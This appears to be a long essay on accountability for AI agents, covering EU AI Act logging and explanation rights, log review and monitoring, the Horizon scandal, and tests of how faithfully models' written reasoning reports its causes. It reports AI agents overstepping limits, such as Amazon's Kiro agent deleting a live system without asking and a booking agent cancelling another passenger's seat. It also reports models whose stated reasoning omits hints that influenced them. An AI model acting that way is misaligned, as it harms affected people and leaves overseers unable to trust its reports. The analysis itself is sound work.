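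None of these duties applies yet. Those for Annex III systems were due in August 2026, but in July *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The duties will now apply to high-risk systems under Annex III from 2 December 2027 and to those under Annex I from 2 August 2028. The stated reasons are delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are covered only if their design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A company could therefore start selling a recruitment agent before December 2027 and avoid the logging duties as long as it did not significantly change the design.

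Article 12 of the EU AI Act is vague about what most logs must contain. It gives a minimum list only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the names of the people who verified the result. The article does not expressly require a recruitment agent's log to name anyone. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls will not satisfy the article when people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from confusion over who was supposed to do what.

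Companies may struggle even with basic record-keeping duties. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that most mid-sized companies have policies on keeping records but often cannot show that the policies cover their AI systems or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs.

When the duties apply, authorities will be able to obtain logs that a provider controls by making a reasoned request, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They must keep the logs confidential. This helps only when an authority already has a reason to ask for them. Many agents will also fall outside these rules. The travel company's booking agent would probably not count as high-risk. The crabby-rathbun operator would probably be exempt too, because the definition of a deployer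 in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes.

### The case for putting traceability first

Some researchers consider records much more central to accountability. They often use the term traceability, which *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes as the ability to reconstruct which configurations and decisions produced a system's behaviour at a given time, and to link the outcome to the people responsible.

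Cheng, Cheng and Siu distinguish transparency, which is about what happened, from accountability, which is about why it happened and who is responsible. They call for "comprehensive decision journaling", in which an agent's operating environment stores the reasons and circumstances behind every decision along with the result. In their example, an agent orders food for a customer allergic to wheat or soy, and the meal contains the ingredient and makes the customer seriously ill. The customer may have described the allergy unclearly, the restaurant's staff may have failed to check the order, the agent may have passed it on wrongly, or the language model may have left the allergy out of a summary. Without a record of each step, everyone involved can blame somebody else.

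*A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) lists the minimum a company should record: when an agent starts, stops or changes state, what it does, what it decides or refers to a human, and what the human then does.

This argument has considerable merit. Nobody can fairly judge conduct they cannot reconstruct, and in the food case a good journal might show exactly where the warning about the allergy disappeared. Kroll adds in *Accountability in Computer Systems* (2020) that records let people judge conduct even when nobody could have written a suitable rule beforehand. People who disagree about what fairness means in lending, for instance, may still agree on a body to review individual cases and decide which were acceptable. That body needs evidence of what the system did and how its makers built it, so in *Outlining Traceability* (2021)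 Kroll calls for records of a system's purpose and construction as well as its actions.

The three-pillar papers and Kroll differ on how much records achieve by themselves. In the papers, the company keeps the journal, reads it, assigns responsibility and corrects the agent. That could prevent the next allergic reaction, but it gives the customer who fell ill no right to question anybody. The papers also do not test whether journals improve conduct, and the later one uses its email agent only as an illustration. Kroll is more cautious. He thinks accountability depends on records, but that records alone do not provide it and achieve little if people ignore them.

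### What even a complete log leaves out

A reader of the email log can easily miss a problem because every entry looks normal. Cheng and colleagues explain that group emails usually need input from several people, including legal and compliance staff and senior managers, but the agent in their log asks for approval only from the person who started the task. That might be acceptable for an office party invitation but a serious failure for a product recall announcement. The log does not include the standard for telling these cases apart, so the reader has to get it from elsewhere.

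The word "permission" can hide the same problem. In the travel case, the agent's account had permission to cancel any booking, but this means only that the software would allow it. Whether the company was entitled to cancel one passenger's seat for another customer's convenience depends on contracts, consumer law and perhaps ordinary decency.

Somebody at the company must also have decided to give the agent such broad access. They may have decided this in a meeting months before the agent's first recorded action, after a colleague's warning or without discussing passengers at all. A log that starts when the agent starts will include the access setting but not the decision behind it. Companies can also record approvals. Azarang proposes checking that each approval came from someone entitled to give it, covered the version the company released, and came after the evidence it relied on. But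 these checks could not establish whether the approver had thought about the risk or simply clicked a button.

Omissions are harder still to record. In June 1996, 37 seconds after the Ariane 5 rocket's first launch, software on a backup system failed because it tried to store a number too large for the available space. The main system was running the same software and failed almost immediately after. The rocket veered off course and destroyed itself, with direct losses of about $370 million. As Kroll recounts, the faulty part of the software kept the rocket balanced on the ground and had no use after lift-off. A perfect log would have recorded the failed calculation, but it would have missed the inquiry's more important finding, that nobody had fully analysed the decision to leave that software running.

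An accurate log can also mislead if its keeper leaves things out. Kroll gives the example of a computerised lottery whose operator could run a fair program millions of times and announce only the result that picked a friend. The record of that run would contain no errors. To discover the fraud, an investigator would need to know about the other runs, which the operator has reason to conceal.

### Reading a million events

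Someone also has to read the logs, which can be enormous. If a company has 500 agents that each produce 2,000 events a day, its daily log contains a million events. At five seconds per event, reading one day's log would take about 1,389 hours, so the company would need 174 people reading for eight hours a day. Five seconds is rarely enough to work out whether an action, such as cancelling a particular seat, was reasonable.

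The obvious alternative is to read a random sample. A 1 per cent sample contains 10,000 events, which two people could just about read in a day. Suppose ten of each day's million events are wrong. The readers will find one error every ten days on average, and about 99 in 100 errors will go unread. The chance of finding none in ten days is about 37 per cent. Sampling works much better for common faults. If 1 per cent of all events were wrong, the same two people would see about a hundred errors a day. But one rare event, such as an agent deleting a customer's records, can matter more than thousands of minor ones.

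Automated review lets a company check every event instead of a sample. Cheng and colleagues propose having AI watch agents around the clock and call in people when something looks unusual. The main difficulty is then false alarms. Suppose a system checks a million events a day, catches all ten errors, and wrongly flags one in every thousand ordinary events. It will produce about 1,010 alerts a day, which would take 17 hours to check at a minute each. Two people could manage that, but only about one alert in a hundred would be real, so they might start dismissing alerts without much thought. If the system wrongly flagged one ordinary event in a hundred, the company would need 21 people to check the alerts.

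Automated review also depends on someone deciding what counts as an error. A program can easily detect that an agent has exceeded its spending limit. It will have more trouble detecting a cancellation that the company's settings allowed but its managers would have refused if asked. Software may also decide whether a person gets involved at all. In the email agent's log, a language model judged whether the conditions for seeking human approval had been met. If it had wrongly decided they hadn't, nobody would have received the request. Someone therefore has to be accountable for the monitoring system as well as the agent.

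A complaint greatly reduces how much of the log the company has to read. If the passenger reports her cancelled seat, the company can go straight to the agent responsible. Reading everything that agent did that day would take less than three hours, and reading the few minutes around the cancellation would take hardly any time. A log is therefore much more useful for investigating a harm someone has noticed than for discovering one nobody has, so people like the passenger need to know an agent was involved and have somewhere to complain.

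### The Post Office and its computer records

Detailed records can also make it harder for people to defend themselves. Britain's Post Office kept the accounts of its local branches, many of them run by sub-postmasters as independent businesses, on a computer system called Horizon. The system sometimes showed that money was missing when it was not. According to the Law Gazette, courts relied on evidence from Horizon to convict more than 900 sub-postmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015.

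English law made that evidence difficult to challenge. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 had required computer evidence to come with proof that the computer was working properly, according to Computer Weekly. Prosecutions could therefore fail on technical grounds, and in 1997 the Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, recommended repealing the rule. Parliament's repeal took effect in 2000, and a common-law presumption that a computer was operating correctly, unless there was evidence to the contrary, replaced the rule. The UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) summarises this presumption as "the computer is always right", unless someone can show that it is not.

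A sub-postmaster accused of stealing money had to raise doubts about Horizon, an accounting system that the Post Office controlled. The Post Office was also the accuser, and it held most of the information that could have raised those doubts, such as records of known faults. Sub-postmasters had very few ways to question the detailed view of every branch's accounts that Horizon gave the Post Office.

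According to DIGIT, the government blames the injustice on deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence properly, and does not think the presumption was the main cause. It says that changing the presumption would not stop someone from misleading a court. The convictions began in 1999, before the presumption replaced the older rule, which gives this view a little support. But the two explanations are compatible, because withholding evidence does far more damage when the law requires the other side to produce it.

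In January 2025 the government opened a 12-week consultation on whether to change the presumption. Later that year, after the public inquiry into the scandal had published the first volume of its final report, the Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* described the presumption as still in force. The journal called for urgent reform and pointed to another case, in which a fault in the court service's software had made evidence disappear or appear to.

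The same thing could happen with an AI agent's log. Suppose the travel company's log showed that the passenger had agreed to give up her seat, but she was certain she had not. The company would have designed the log, stored it and chosen which parts to hand over. If the regulator assumed the log was correct, the passenger would have to find a fault in a system she had never seen. Kroll argues that records must be faithful and protected from alteration, and that the overseer and everyone relying on the overseer must be able to see that they are. An independent log from the airline would help, because the passenger's case would no longer depend entirely on the company's version.

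In their response to the consultation, researchers from the Probable Futures project propose shifting the burden of proof to the prosecution and its expert witnesses. Courts would apply the lightest scrutiny to simple, regulated devices that follow fixed rules and the heaviest to complex probabilistic systems. Agents built on language models would presumably belong in the second group.

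## The difference between explaining a decision and justifying it

Even a log that everyone trusts only records what an agent did. People who lose a benefit or a contract usually want to know why the decision was made and whether it was right. The first question calls for an explanation, which is an account of how or why the decision came about, and the second calls for a justification, which is an argument that the decision was right, or at least permitted, under a stated standard.

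### A refused benefit claim

In an invented case, a housing agency lets an AI agent decide benefit claims. The agency's rules exclude anyone with more than €10,000 in savings, not counting money held for someone else. A woman applies with €12,000 in her account, €5,000 of which belongs to her mother. Her file also contains an old note in which a caseworker wondered whether she was hiding a partner's income. The agent refuses the claim.

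| Type of account | In the benefit case | What may still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Record of steps | The log shows that the agent opened the file, read the bank statement and the note, and sent a refusal | Which document led to the refusal |
| Causal explanation | Engineers run the claim again and find that the agent approves it once they delete the note | Any reason given to the claimant |
| Stated reason | The agency's letter tells her that she has more than €10,000 in savings | Whether the rules support that reason |
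| Justification | The agency argues that all €12,000 counts as her savings under the rules | Whether the argument is any good |

Engineers can't tell from the log which document led to the refusal, because the agent read both within seconds. They can find out by changing one thing at a time. If the agent still refuses the claim when they lower the balance to €7,000, but approves it when they remove the note, then the note caused the refusal. The claimant will not know that the letter gave the wrong reason unless someone tells her.

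Knowing what caused a decision does not make it right. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) describes a system that finds unexpected behaviour in language models and edits the prompt to discover what caused it. In one case, a model had helped an employee secretly bypass safety review and legal oversight, and the system traced this to a line in the model's instructions telling it to be "direct, honest, and bold". That line explains why the model helped the employee, but it would be a very poor justification for doing so.

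An agency may also be able to justify a result that its agent reached for a bad reason. If the claimant really was hiding a partner's income, the refusal might be correct under the rules, even though the agent's only basis for it was an old suspicion. Courts have had to decide whether an agency may defend itself this way.

### The duty to give reasons

The housing agency knows far more about the refusal than the claimant does. Accountability usually involves this imbalance, and Kun notes that a forum can often get detailed information only if the party it is questioning cooperates. Many legal systems therefore require the public body that made a decision to explain it. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights obliges the EU administration to give reasons for its decisions. In Goldberg v. Kelly (1970), the US Supreme Court ruled that New York had to offer people a hearing before it stopped their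 welfare payments, and that the official deciding the case should state the reasons and evidence for the decision.

American law also restricts an agency's use of reasons it thinks of after making a decision. The leading case, SEC v. Chenery (1943), concerned managers of a utility company who had bought its shares while the company was reorganising. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, refused to let them exchange those shares on the same terms as other shareholders. It based its order on what it understood to be the courts' established rules for people in positions of trust, but the Supreme Court found that those rules did not forbid the purchases. The SEC also defended the order by citing its experience with company reorganisations. The Court refused to consider this argument because the SEC had not relied on it when making the order.

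The case went back to the SEC, which reached the same result, this time basing its decision on its own experience. The Supreme Court upheld the new order in 1947, so the managers received a better explanation but still lost the benefit of their shares.

The Chenery rule is more than a formality, even with that outcome, because a missing reason counts against the agency, whose order fails, rather than against the person challenging it. If the rule applied to the housing agency, its lawyers could not defend the refusal in court by bringing up the partner's income. The agency would have to decide the claim again on that ground, which should give the claimant a chance to answer the suspicion. The rule also discourages officials from deciding first and looking for reasons afterwards. This is more tempting with AI, because a language model can write a plausible argument for almost any decision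 in seconds.

The Chenery rule applies when American courts review the decisions of government agencies. It would not bind the travel company whose agent cancelled a passenger's seat. Private companies generally have to give reasons only when a law or contract requires it.

### The Dun & Bradstreet judgment

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, identified in court papers as CK, because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given equal weight to certain social and demographic data about her. It also gave her a score that suggested very good credit, which contradicted the assessment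 that led the operator to refuse her.

In October 2019 an Austrian court ruled that this information was insufficient. Dun & Bradstreet provided nothing more, and the city authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that CK had already received enough, so she went to court again. A court-appointed expert thought the company should disclose its mathematical formula, the data it had used about her, and the value it had assigned to each factor. The expert also wanted a list of scores the company had calculated by the same method over the surrounding year, so that CK could check the answer.

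The Austrian court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the GDPR required. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, the Court held that a company cannot meet its duty merely by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of an automated decision in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough to count as an explanation. The same reasoning would apply to a housing agency that sent a refused claimant the agent's complete log.

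The company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how, even if the system is complex. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. The housing agency, for example, could tell the claimant that its agent would have approved her claim if the caseworker's note had not been in the file.

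The word "actually" rules out explanations that are merely plausible. If the assessment sent to the phone operator differed from the score sent to CK, Dun & Bradstreet must explain the difference and how it reached the real result. The company had also objected that the information was a trade secret. The Court ruled that in such cases the company must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep a law that generally denied people access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

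The GDPR normally requires an answer within a month of a request, with up to two more months for difficult cases. The Court of Justice ruled in February 2025, more than five years after CK won her case in Austria. CK bore most of the consequences of the missing explanation, even though Dun & Bradstreet was legally required to provide it.

The judgment also does not require a justification. According to the Court, the explanation is meant to let people give their view of a decision and contest it. Dun & Bradstreet had to tell CK how it had used details such as her date of birth, address and sex, but it did not have to argue that these were fair grounds for refusing her a €10 phone contract. She would have to contest the decision to get that argument.

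### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing, so an organisation may try to avoid it by having an employee approve what the AI recommends. Article 86 of the AI Act does not require the decision to be fully automated. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on output from a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt, and the right applies only where other EU law, such as the GDPR, does not already provide it.

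The housing agent would probably qualify. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, or to reduce or revoke them.

It is less clear when claimants can rely on Article 86. The Digital Omnibus postponed the Act's logging duties but not this article, which has formally applied since 2 August 2026. However, it also postponed the rules for classifying systems as high-risk until December 2027 (Council of the European Union, 2026). An agency could argue that no system is legally high-risk until those rules apply, so nobody yet has a right to an explanation under Article 86. A claimant could reply that the article refers to a list that already exists, and that lawmakers would have postponed the article if they had wanted to. An agency already using its agent by December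 2027 might even claim the 2030 deadline for public authorities' systems, which also appears in FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

| | Decisions by US federal agencies | GDPR | Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must explain? | The agency | The organisation that controls the personal data | The deployer |
| To what standard? | The grounds it relied on, clearly enough for a court to review them | A concise and intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied | A clear and meaningful account of the AI system's role and the decision's main elements |
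| By when? | When it decides | Normally within a month of a request | The article sets no deadline |
| What if the explanation is missing? | A court can set the decision aside | A regulator or court can order the organisation to provide it | The person can complain to the authority that supervises AI systems |

In *From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems*, Williams, Cloete and colleagues distinguish information that an organisation pushes out from information that people must pull out of it. An agency that includes reasons in its decision pushes them out. Both European rights depend on a request, so they help only people who suspect that an AI system was involved and know that they can ask. Williams and colleagues also argue that requirements to make AI transparent or understandable achieve little unless somebody is accountable for failing to meet them. Article 86 seems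 weak by this test because it sets no deadline and no penalty of its own.

### Whether a model's written reasoning can serve as its account

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, in a text called a chain of thought. The housing agency could attach this text to its refusal letter. This would cost almost nothing, and most claimants would find the text much easier to read than a log. But the text would explain the refusal only if it described what led to the decision, and researchers have tested how often chains of thought do this.

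In the usual test, researchers ask a model the same question twice, first without a hint and then with one that points to a particular wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, they assume the hint influenced it and check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint. The faithfulness rate is the share of these switched answers whose reasoning mentions the hint.

Anthropic ran a well-known version of this test in 2025. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning for only 25 per cent of the answers the hint influenced, compared with 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length is a poor sign that a model has disclosed what influenced its answer.

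Young repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six types of hint. In 10,276 of the 41,832 runs, the model changed its answer to match the hint. The written reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of these cases. This rate ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent across models, and larger models did not consistently have higher rates. It also varied greatly with the type of hint.

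| What the hint told the model | Influenced answers that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believed this was the answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question listed this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grading system expected this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone had obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

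The table leaves out hints that only changed the order of the options, because they influenced few answers and contained no text to mention. The models' reasoning was least reliable about pressure to be consistent or to agree with an expert. Such pressure could easily affect a benefits agent, whose files are full of earlier decisions and caseworkers' opinions.

These percentages depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent in Young's test and 39 per cent in Anthropic's, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit, the model had changed, or the judges applied a looser definition of acknowledgement. Classifying Young's results differently raised the overall rate from 69.7 to 82.6 per cent. *CRoS* (2026), a more recent paper that proposes a training method to make reasoning more faithful, tries to make the test cleaner. It uses only questions that the model first answers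 correctly, and asks them without multiple-choice options so that the model is less likely to reach the hinted answer by chance.

Claimants may see something less informative than the chain of thought, because companies often show users only the final answer. Young searched both texts for words connected with the hints and found them in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young suggests that models systematically suppress acknowledgement of the hints. A simpler possibility is that a short answer to an exam question leaves out most of the reasoning. In either case, a claimant who receives only the final letter would not see the acknowledgement.

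Later tests went beyond exam questions. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) examined decisions by four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. At the first stage, between 92 and 100 per cent of the models' stated rationales amounted to weighing expected costs and benefits, so they revealed little about what would have changed a decision. When the researchers altered details of the cases, the explanations omitted some changes that had substantially affected the decisions. The paper limits its conclusion to these omissions because a changed number is easier to name than a subtle change in wording.

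A model's written reasoning can also mention the right factors without influencing its answer. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) tests this by altering the model's internal activity at a single written step, as if the step had reached a different conclusion, and checking whether the final answer changes to match. The written steps affected the answer more reliably in the more capable of the two models tested. In the weaker model, they had less influence on the answer as the tasks got harder. Newer models may therefore explain their answers more faithfully, although this comparison involved only two models.

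Asking a model why it acted may not help much either. Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models to predict how changes to a prompt would alter a model's behaviour. They trained each one on data about itself and, separately, on data about the other. Neither predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did, which suggests that they had no special access to the causes of their own actions. Earlier studies of this question had conflicting results.

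Testing the agent may be better than asking it. In one of Karvonen and colleagues' investigations, a model misdescribed what a short piece of code did in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed two misleading terms in the code, the model made the mistake in only one of 30. A full investigation of this kind costs about one or two dollars, so a housing agency could afford to test a disputed refusal. The agency would need to have kept the same version of the agent and everything the agent had read. The method also works best when a behaviour has one clear cause, and some refusals will not have one.

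Judging by these experiments, written reasoning is more useful for establishing that something influenced a decision than for ruling it out. If the housing agent dwells on the caseworker's note in its reasoning, the agency has good reason to investigate the note, but if the agent does not mention it, the agency cannot safely conclude that the note made no difference.

### Why a trace cannot answer for a decision

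Better training might eventually make written reasoning completely faithful. It would then be an excellent causal explanation, but there is an argument that it would still not amount to an account in the sense that accountability requires:

1. Accountability requires an actor to justify its conduct to a forum.
2. Only a party that is bound by the relevant standard can offer that justification.
3. A trace, such as a log or a model's written reasoning, is evidence about conduct. It is not a plea, meaning a party's own answer to a complaint.
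4. A trace therefore cannot make anyone accountable unless a party bound by the standard also answers for the decision.

The first premise follows from Bovens's definition. The second is more doubtful, because almost anyone can write a justification. A law student could argue that the mother's €5,000 counts as the claimant's savings, and so could the agent. If the argument fails, the student loses nothing, but the agency would have to reverse the refusal and pay the benefit. If it succeeds, the agency should expect other claimants to hold it to the same reading of the rules. The second premise is therefore true only in the sense that the agency alone can commit itself to a justification.

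Lechterman cites Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, who argue that an AI system can itself be accountable without being morally responsible, since people can sanction it by modifying or deleting it. Deleting the housing agent might protect future claimants, but it would not give this claimant the benefit that the rules require the agency to pay her.

The third premise no longer holds once somebody adopts the trace. If an official reads the agent's reasoning, checks it against the file and the rules, and signs the letter, the reasoning becomes the agency's own answer and a court can hold the agency to it. An official who signs without checking also commits the agency, but possibly to a false account of how it reached the decision. The argument therefore allows AI to draft reasons, provided that the agency takes responsibility for them.

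### Whether people do any better

People also invent reasons for their choices. In a study that the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. When the researchers asked why, nobody mentioned position. This is very similar to the hint test, and the shoppers' faithfulness rate was zero. If courts accept reasons from officials with the same weakness, it may seem unfair to reject a machine's reasons.

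The comparison does show that it would be unreasonable to demand perfect self-knowledge from AI. But courts rely less on officials' self-knowledge than the objection assumes. In Chenery, the Supreme Court found that the law did not support the grounds the SEC had given for its order. It did not need to know what the commissioners had been thinking. An official who gives the housing claimant a bad reason can lose the case whether or not the reason was sincere.

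The actual cause of a decision still matters for some complaints. A refusal that depended on the claimant's ethnicity would be discriminatory even if her savings were also too high. This is hard to investigate when a human official made the decision, because nobody can make the official decide the same claim again with one detail changed and no memory of the first attempt. Engineers can run this test on many AI agents. Agencies that use such agents could therefore offer better evidence of what caused a decision than they can for their own staff, and it seems fair to expect them to do so.

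### Whether good results are enough

Another objection is that reasons matter less if the decisions are good. Doctors prescribe some medicines without fully understanding how they work, because trials show that patients get better. If an agent decides benefit claims more accurately than officials, insisting on reasons could delay payments or keep a worse system in place.

Suppose officials decide 95 per cent of claims correctly and the agent 99 per cent. Out of 100,000 claims, the agent would make 1,000 mistakes instead of 5,000, which is a strong argument for using it. But the accuracy rate would not help the 1,000 people affected find out that their claims had been decided wrongly. The claimant with her mother's money in her account could spot the error as soon as the agency told her it had counted all €12,000. Measuring the agent's accuracy also requires someone to work out which decisions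 were correct, which means applying the rules to individual claims.

The agency could therefore use the error rate to justify choosing the agent, but it would need the rules and the facts of the claim to justify refusing this woman. Results may be enough where mistakes do little harm and are easy to notice, as when an agent picks a slow route to a meeting. They are a poor substitute for reasons when someone has a legal right to the correct decision and cannot tell from the result whether she received it.

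## Who must answer for what an AI agent does

The woman whose benefit claim the housing agency refused at least knows whom to ask, because the same agency ran the agent and sent the letter. Other agents depend on several organisations. One trains the model, another writes the tools and a third puts the agent to work. If such an agent harms someone, each organisation may have a fairly good reason to say that another should answer for it.

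### The problem of many hands

In 1980 the political scientist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to what a large organisation does that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible for the result. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) lists three other barriers to accountability from her work: people attribute harm to a bug as if nobody had caused it, they shift blame to a convenient target, and companies profit from owning software while disclaiming liability for it.

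If the booking agent in the invented travel case had started a sub-agent (a second AI agent) to make the change, five parties would have contributed to cancelling the passenger's seat.

| Party | Part in the cancellation | Likely defence |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Trained the model that chose to cancel the seat | It never saw the bookings or set the permissions |
| Tool maker | Wrote the software that sends commands to airlines | The tool carried out a valid command |
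| Travel company (the deployer) | Let the agent cancel any booking | It relied on the provider's safety tests |
| Customer (the user) | Asked for an earlier flight | They never asked for anyone else's seat |
| Sub-agent | Sent the cancellation | It followed the booking agent's instructions |

All five defences could be true, and a complete log might confirm them all. The passenger would then know what each party did, but not which one owed her an explanation.

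Sometimes the harm comes from how a system's parts interact. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) examines hiring software, in which one supplier's program may read the CVs, another's may rank the applicants, and the employer may set the pass mark. Suppose the first program correctly records a year of parental leave as a gap, the second deducts a point for any gap, and the employer interviews only people with full marks. Each step looks harmless, but together they exclude everyone who took the leave.

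Sharma and Molamohammadi argue that no single party could see enough to audit such a system, even if all of them cooperated. That seems too strong, because cooperating companies could give everything to one auditor. But suppliers often have little reason to cooperate. New York City's law on hiring software, for example, places all the duties on employers and lets suppliers decline to take part in audits by citing trade secrets.

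Bovens's 2007 article describes four ways for a forum to deal with the problem of many hands. It can hold the whole organisation to account, or the person at the top, or every member for everything it does, or each member for their own part. These work best inside one organisation. A minister can answer for a whole department because the minister can give its staff orders, but nobody is in charge of both the travel company and the model provider. A forum facing a chain of companies has to choose one of them or question each about its own part.

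### The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

If one person built and ran an agent alone, there would be no problem of many hands, but there could still be what the philosopher Andreas Matthias in 2004 called a responsibility gap. He argued that people can fairly be held responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control what it does. The makers and operators of machines that learn from experience are less and less able to do this, so such a machine might cause harm for which nobody deserves the blame.

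The gap is narrower for accountability than for blame. The travel company could not have predicted that its agent would cancel seat 14C on a particular morning, but it could easily have predicted that an agent able to cancel any booking would sometimes cancel the wrong one. A regulator can therefore ask the company to justify giving the agent that permission, whether or not anyone deserves moral blame for the cancellation.

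The opposite mistake is to blame the person nearest to an automated system when that person had little control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame and so protect the system and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

*The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) gives the example of an outage at Amazon in December 2025. Amazon's coding agent Kiro was assigned to fix a fault in a service that shows cloud customers their costs. Without asking anyone, it deleted the live system and began to rebuild it, and customers in mainland China lost the service for 13 hours. Amazon attributed the outage to "user error" because an engineer's permissions had been too broad. Amazon required two people to approve such changes but had never extended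 that rule to AI agents.

Nobody could have stopped the outage once it had started, but narrower permissions or a wider approval rule would have prevented it. Medsker and Virmani's conclusion that no human could have prevented it is therefore too broad, and Amazon had a point about the permissions. But a company decides what access its engineers have and which rules apply to its agents. Calling the outage "user error" draws attention to the engineer and away from those decisions.

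Requiring a human to approve an agent's actions can create more crumple zones, where people take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. Suppose an employee has to approve 400 actions in an eight-hour day, which leaves 72 seconds for each. If the screen shows only the proposed action, the employee cannot tell what information the agent used or whether anyone could undo the result. When something goes wrong, the company can still name that employee to the regulator as the person who approved the action.

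### Whether accountability can be impossible

Nguyen and colleagues think researchers have been too optimistic in treating these problems as obstacles that better standards, audits or institutions could remove. They argue that some arrangements of people, institutions and AI systems make accountability impossible, which they call constitutive AI unaccountability.

The researchers searched a research database, which returned 472 results, and selected 15 papers for close analysis. They then reanalysed 27 interviews with AI professionals that they had conducted for a broader project on accountability. Thirteen of the interviewees had a technical background, seven had a legal one, and seven worked on the social side of AI. The researchers drew 20 conditions in nine categories from the papers and interviews, and turned each condition into a question that a regulator or company could ask about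 a system.

| Category | Conditions | What the category covers |
|---|---|---|
| Actor network dynamics | 4 | Responsibility spreads within companies, between companies and along chains of agents, or powerful companies escape the rules |
| Sanction incapacity | 3 | The party in question is not one that anybody can sue, fine or punish |
| Regulatory gap | 2 | The law is unclear, or developers have no contact with the standards |
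| Systemic ambiguity | 2 | Nobody can explain an output or trace it to a person or decision |
| Moral incapacity | 1 | The party cannot understand consequences or learn from them |
| Temporal rationalisation | 2 | The system acts too fast for people to oversee, or changes until the safeguards no longer fit |
| Accountability displacement | 4 | People shift blame, defer to the AI, treat it as a person, or hold responsibility without authority |
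| Ideological rationalisation | 1 | People describe AI as inevitable or too complex to govern |
| Economic-driven prioritisation | 1 | Speed and profit come before accountability |

The interviews added two conditions that none of the papers had mentioned. One is that some people building AI systems know nothing about the standards that apply to them. The other is the assumption that nobody can punish an AI, which interviewees stated without giving a legal or philosophical reason. The study is useful for identifying what can go wrong, but it cannot establish how often each condition prevents accountability in practice.

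In arguing for impossibility, Nguyen and colleagues compare being accountable with being a company director. An institution has to appoint a director, however much the person knows about business, and it appoints only people it expects to be able to do the job. They argue that an accountable party must likewise be able to justify its conduct, submit to judgement and face consequences. If an arrangement contains no such party, a forum has nobody to call to account.

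Sanction incapacity is the plainest example. As one interviewee, an engineering manager, put it, "we cannot put an algorithm to jail". An AI agent usually has neither money of its own nor managers who share its losses, and this seems to explain why it is hard to sanction better than its lack of feelings does. Nguyen and colleagues think sanction incapacity follows logically from moral incapacity, because a sanction cannot work if its target cannot understand or experience it. But companies cannot feel remorse or go to prison either, and courts regularly fine them. Fines work on companies because they have money and are run by people who dislike losing it.

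Recursive diffusion means that the chain of contributors keeps growing. An agent may start sub-agents that start others, or a company may train one model on another's output. If an agent starts three sub-agents and each new one starts three more, there will be 120 sub-agents after four rounds. It could be very hard to work out which one caused a mistake, but it might still be easy to find someone to answer for it, because all 120 could be running on the travel company's account. The problem gets much harder when sub-agents pass work to agents that other companies run.

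Nominal responsibility exists when the formally responsible person has no authority to intervene. The travel company might appoint a "head of agent safety" who cannot change the agent's permissions or switch it off. A regulator that questioned this person would get an answer from someone who could not have acted differently and cannot promise any change. Only six passages in the researchers' material mention this condition, three in the papers and three in the interviews, but it is one way an organisation could create a moral crumple zone in advance.

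### The attack on the matplotlib maintainer

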